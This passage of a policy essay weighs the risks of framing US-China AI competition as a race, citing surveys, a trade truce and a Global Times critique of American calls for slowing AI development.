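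Two months is too short to see whether new language changes policy. If constructivists are right, officials would first have to get used to treating the other side as a partner in managing accidents, and new officials would have to learn the job that way. Export rules would take years to reflect this.

A step that carries a risk for the government that takes it would be better evidence. A government that used the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident would reveal a weakness to its rival. One that let inspectors into a data centre, or gave up a restriction in return for a limit it could check, would risk more. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the truce in their trade dispute was due to run out on 10 January 2027. Further promises of friendship in Miami would add little to the evidence from the autumn.

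### The risks of a better story

A reassuring account of China could be false. Suppose American officials had accepted in 2025 that China wasn't racing and had stopped looking for signs that it was. If Beijing then started a crash programme in 2027, they might notice it late. The United States would lose some sales and some military strength through the delay if Dan Wang is right that neither country can gain a decisive advantage, but it could lose its independence if Aschenbrenner is right that one can.

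The opposite mistake, racing against an opponent who isn't racing, also does harm. Calling either policy the cautious one assumes that the mistake it avoids is the worse one.

Analysts could reduce both risks by replacing the story of a race with dated judgements of China's aims, each with a list of the signs that would overturn it, such as Chinese researchers ceasing to publish. Officials would then keep watching China without assuming what they will find. But such judgements are much less memorable than a race, which is a real disadvantage in politics.

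Stories about a shared danger can backfire. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but found the reverse. They suggest that some people may see military AI as a dangerous necessity. Because their survey found only a correlation, it can't show what would happen if a campaign made people more afraid. Still, people already cite the fear of losing control of AI as a reason to develop it before their rivals do.

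Changing the rhetoric alone might also have little effect in Beijing. China's pursuit of technological independence is partly a response to American actions, according to research presented in Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology*. If Washington stopped talking about a race but kept every chip control, Chinese officials would have little reason to change their policy.

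People who offer an alternative to the race story have interests too. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, commissioned a poll that found AI guardrails more popular than leading China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The poll deserves the same scrutiny as a company's warning about China, though its sponsor's interests are no reason to dismiss it.

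The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published a counter-story about the American companies' September call for a slowdown. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought the companies that wanted to slow down and the officials who refused both wanted American supremacy. One expert, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

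The suspicion has some basis. Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same letter that called for a slowdown, so a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder which country was supposed to slow down. But the *Global Times* version also suits Beijing, because it gives Chinese developers a reason to ignore a safety warning. It resembles the American argument that regulation helps China. In both cases, critics treat a proposal for restraint as evidence of what the rival is plotting, and nothing in the proposal's wording can disprove the charge. Limits on American companies would be harder to dismiss if Chinese inspectors could verify them.
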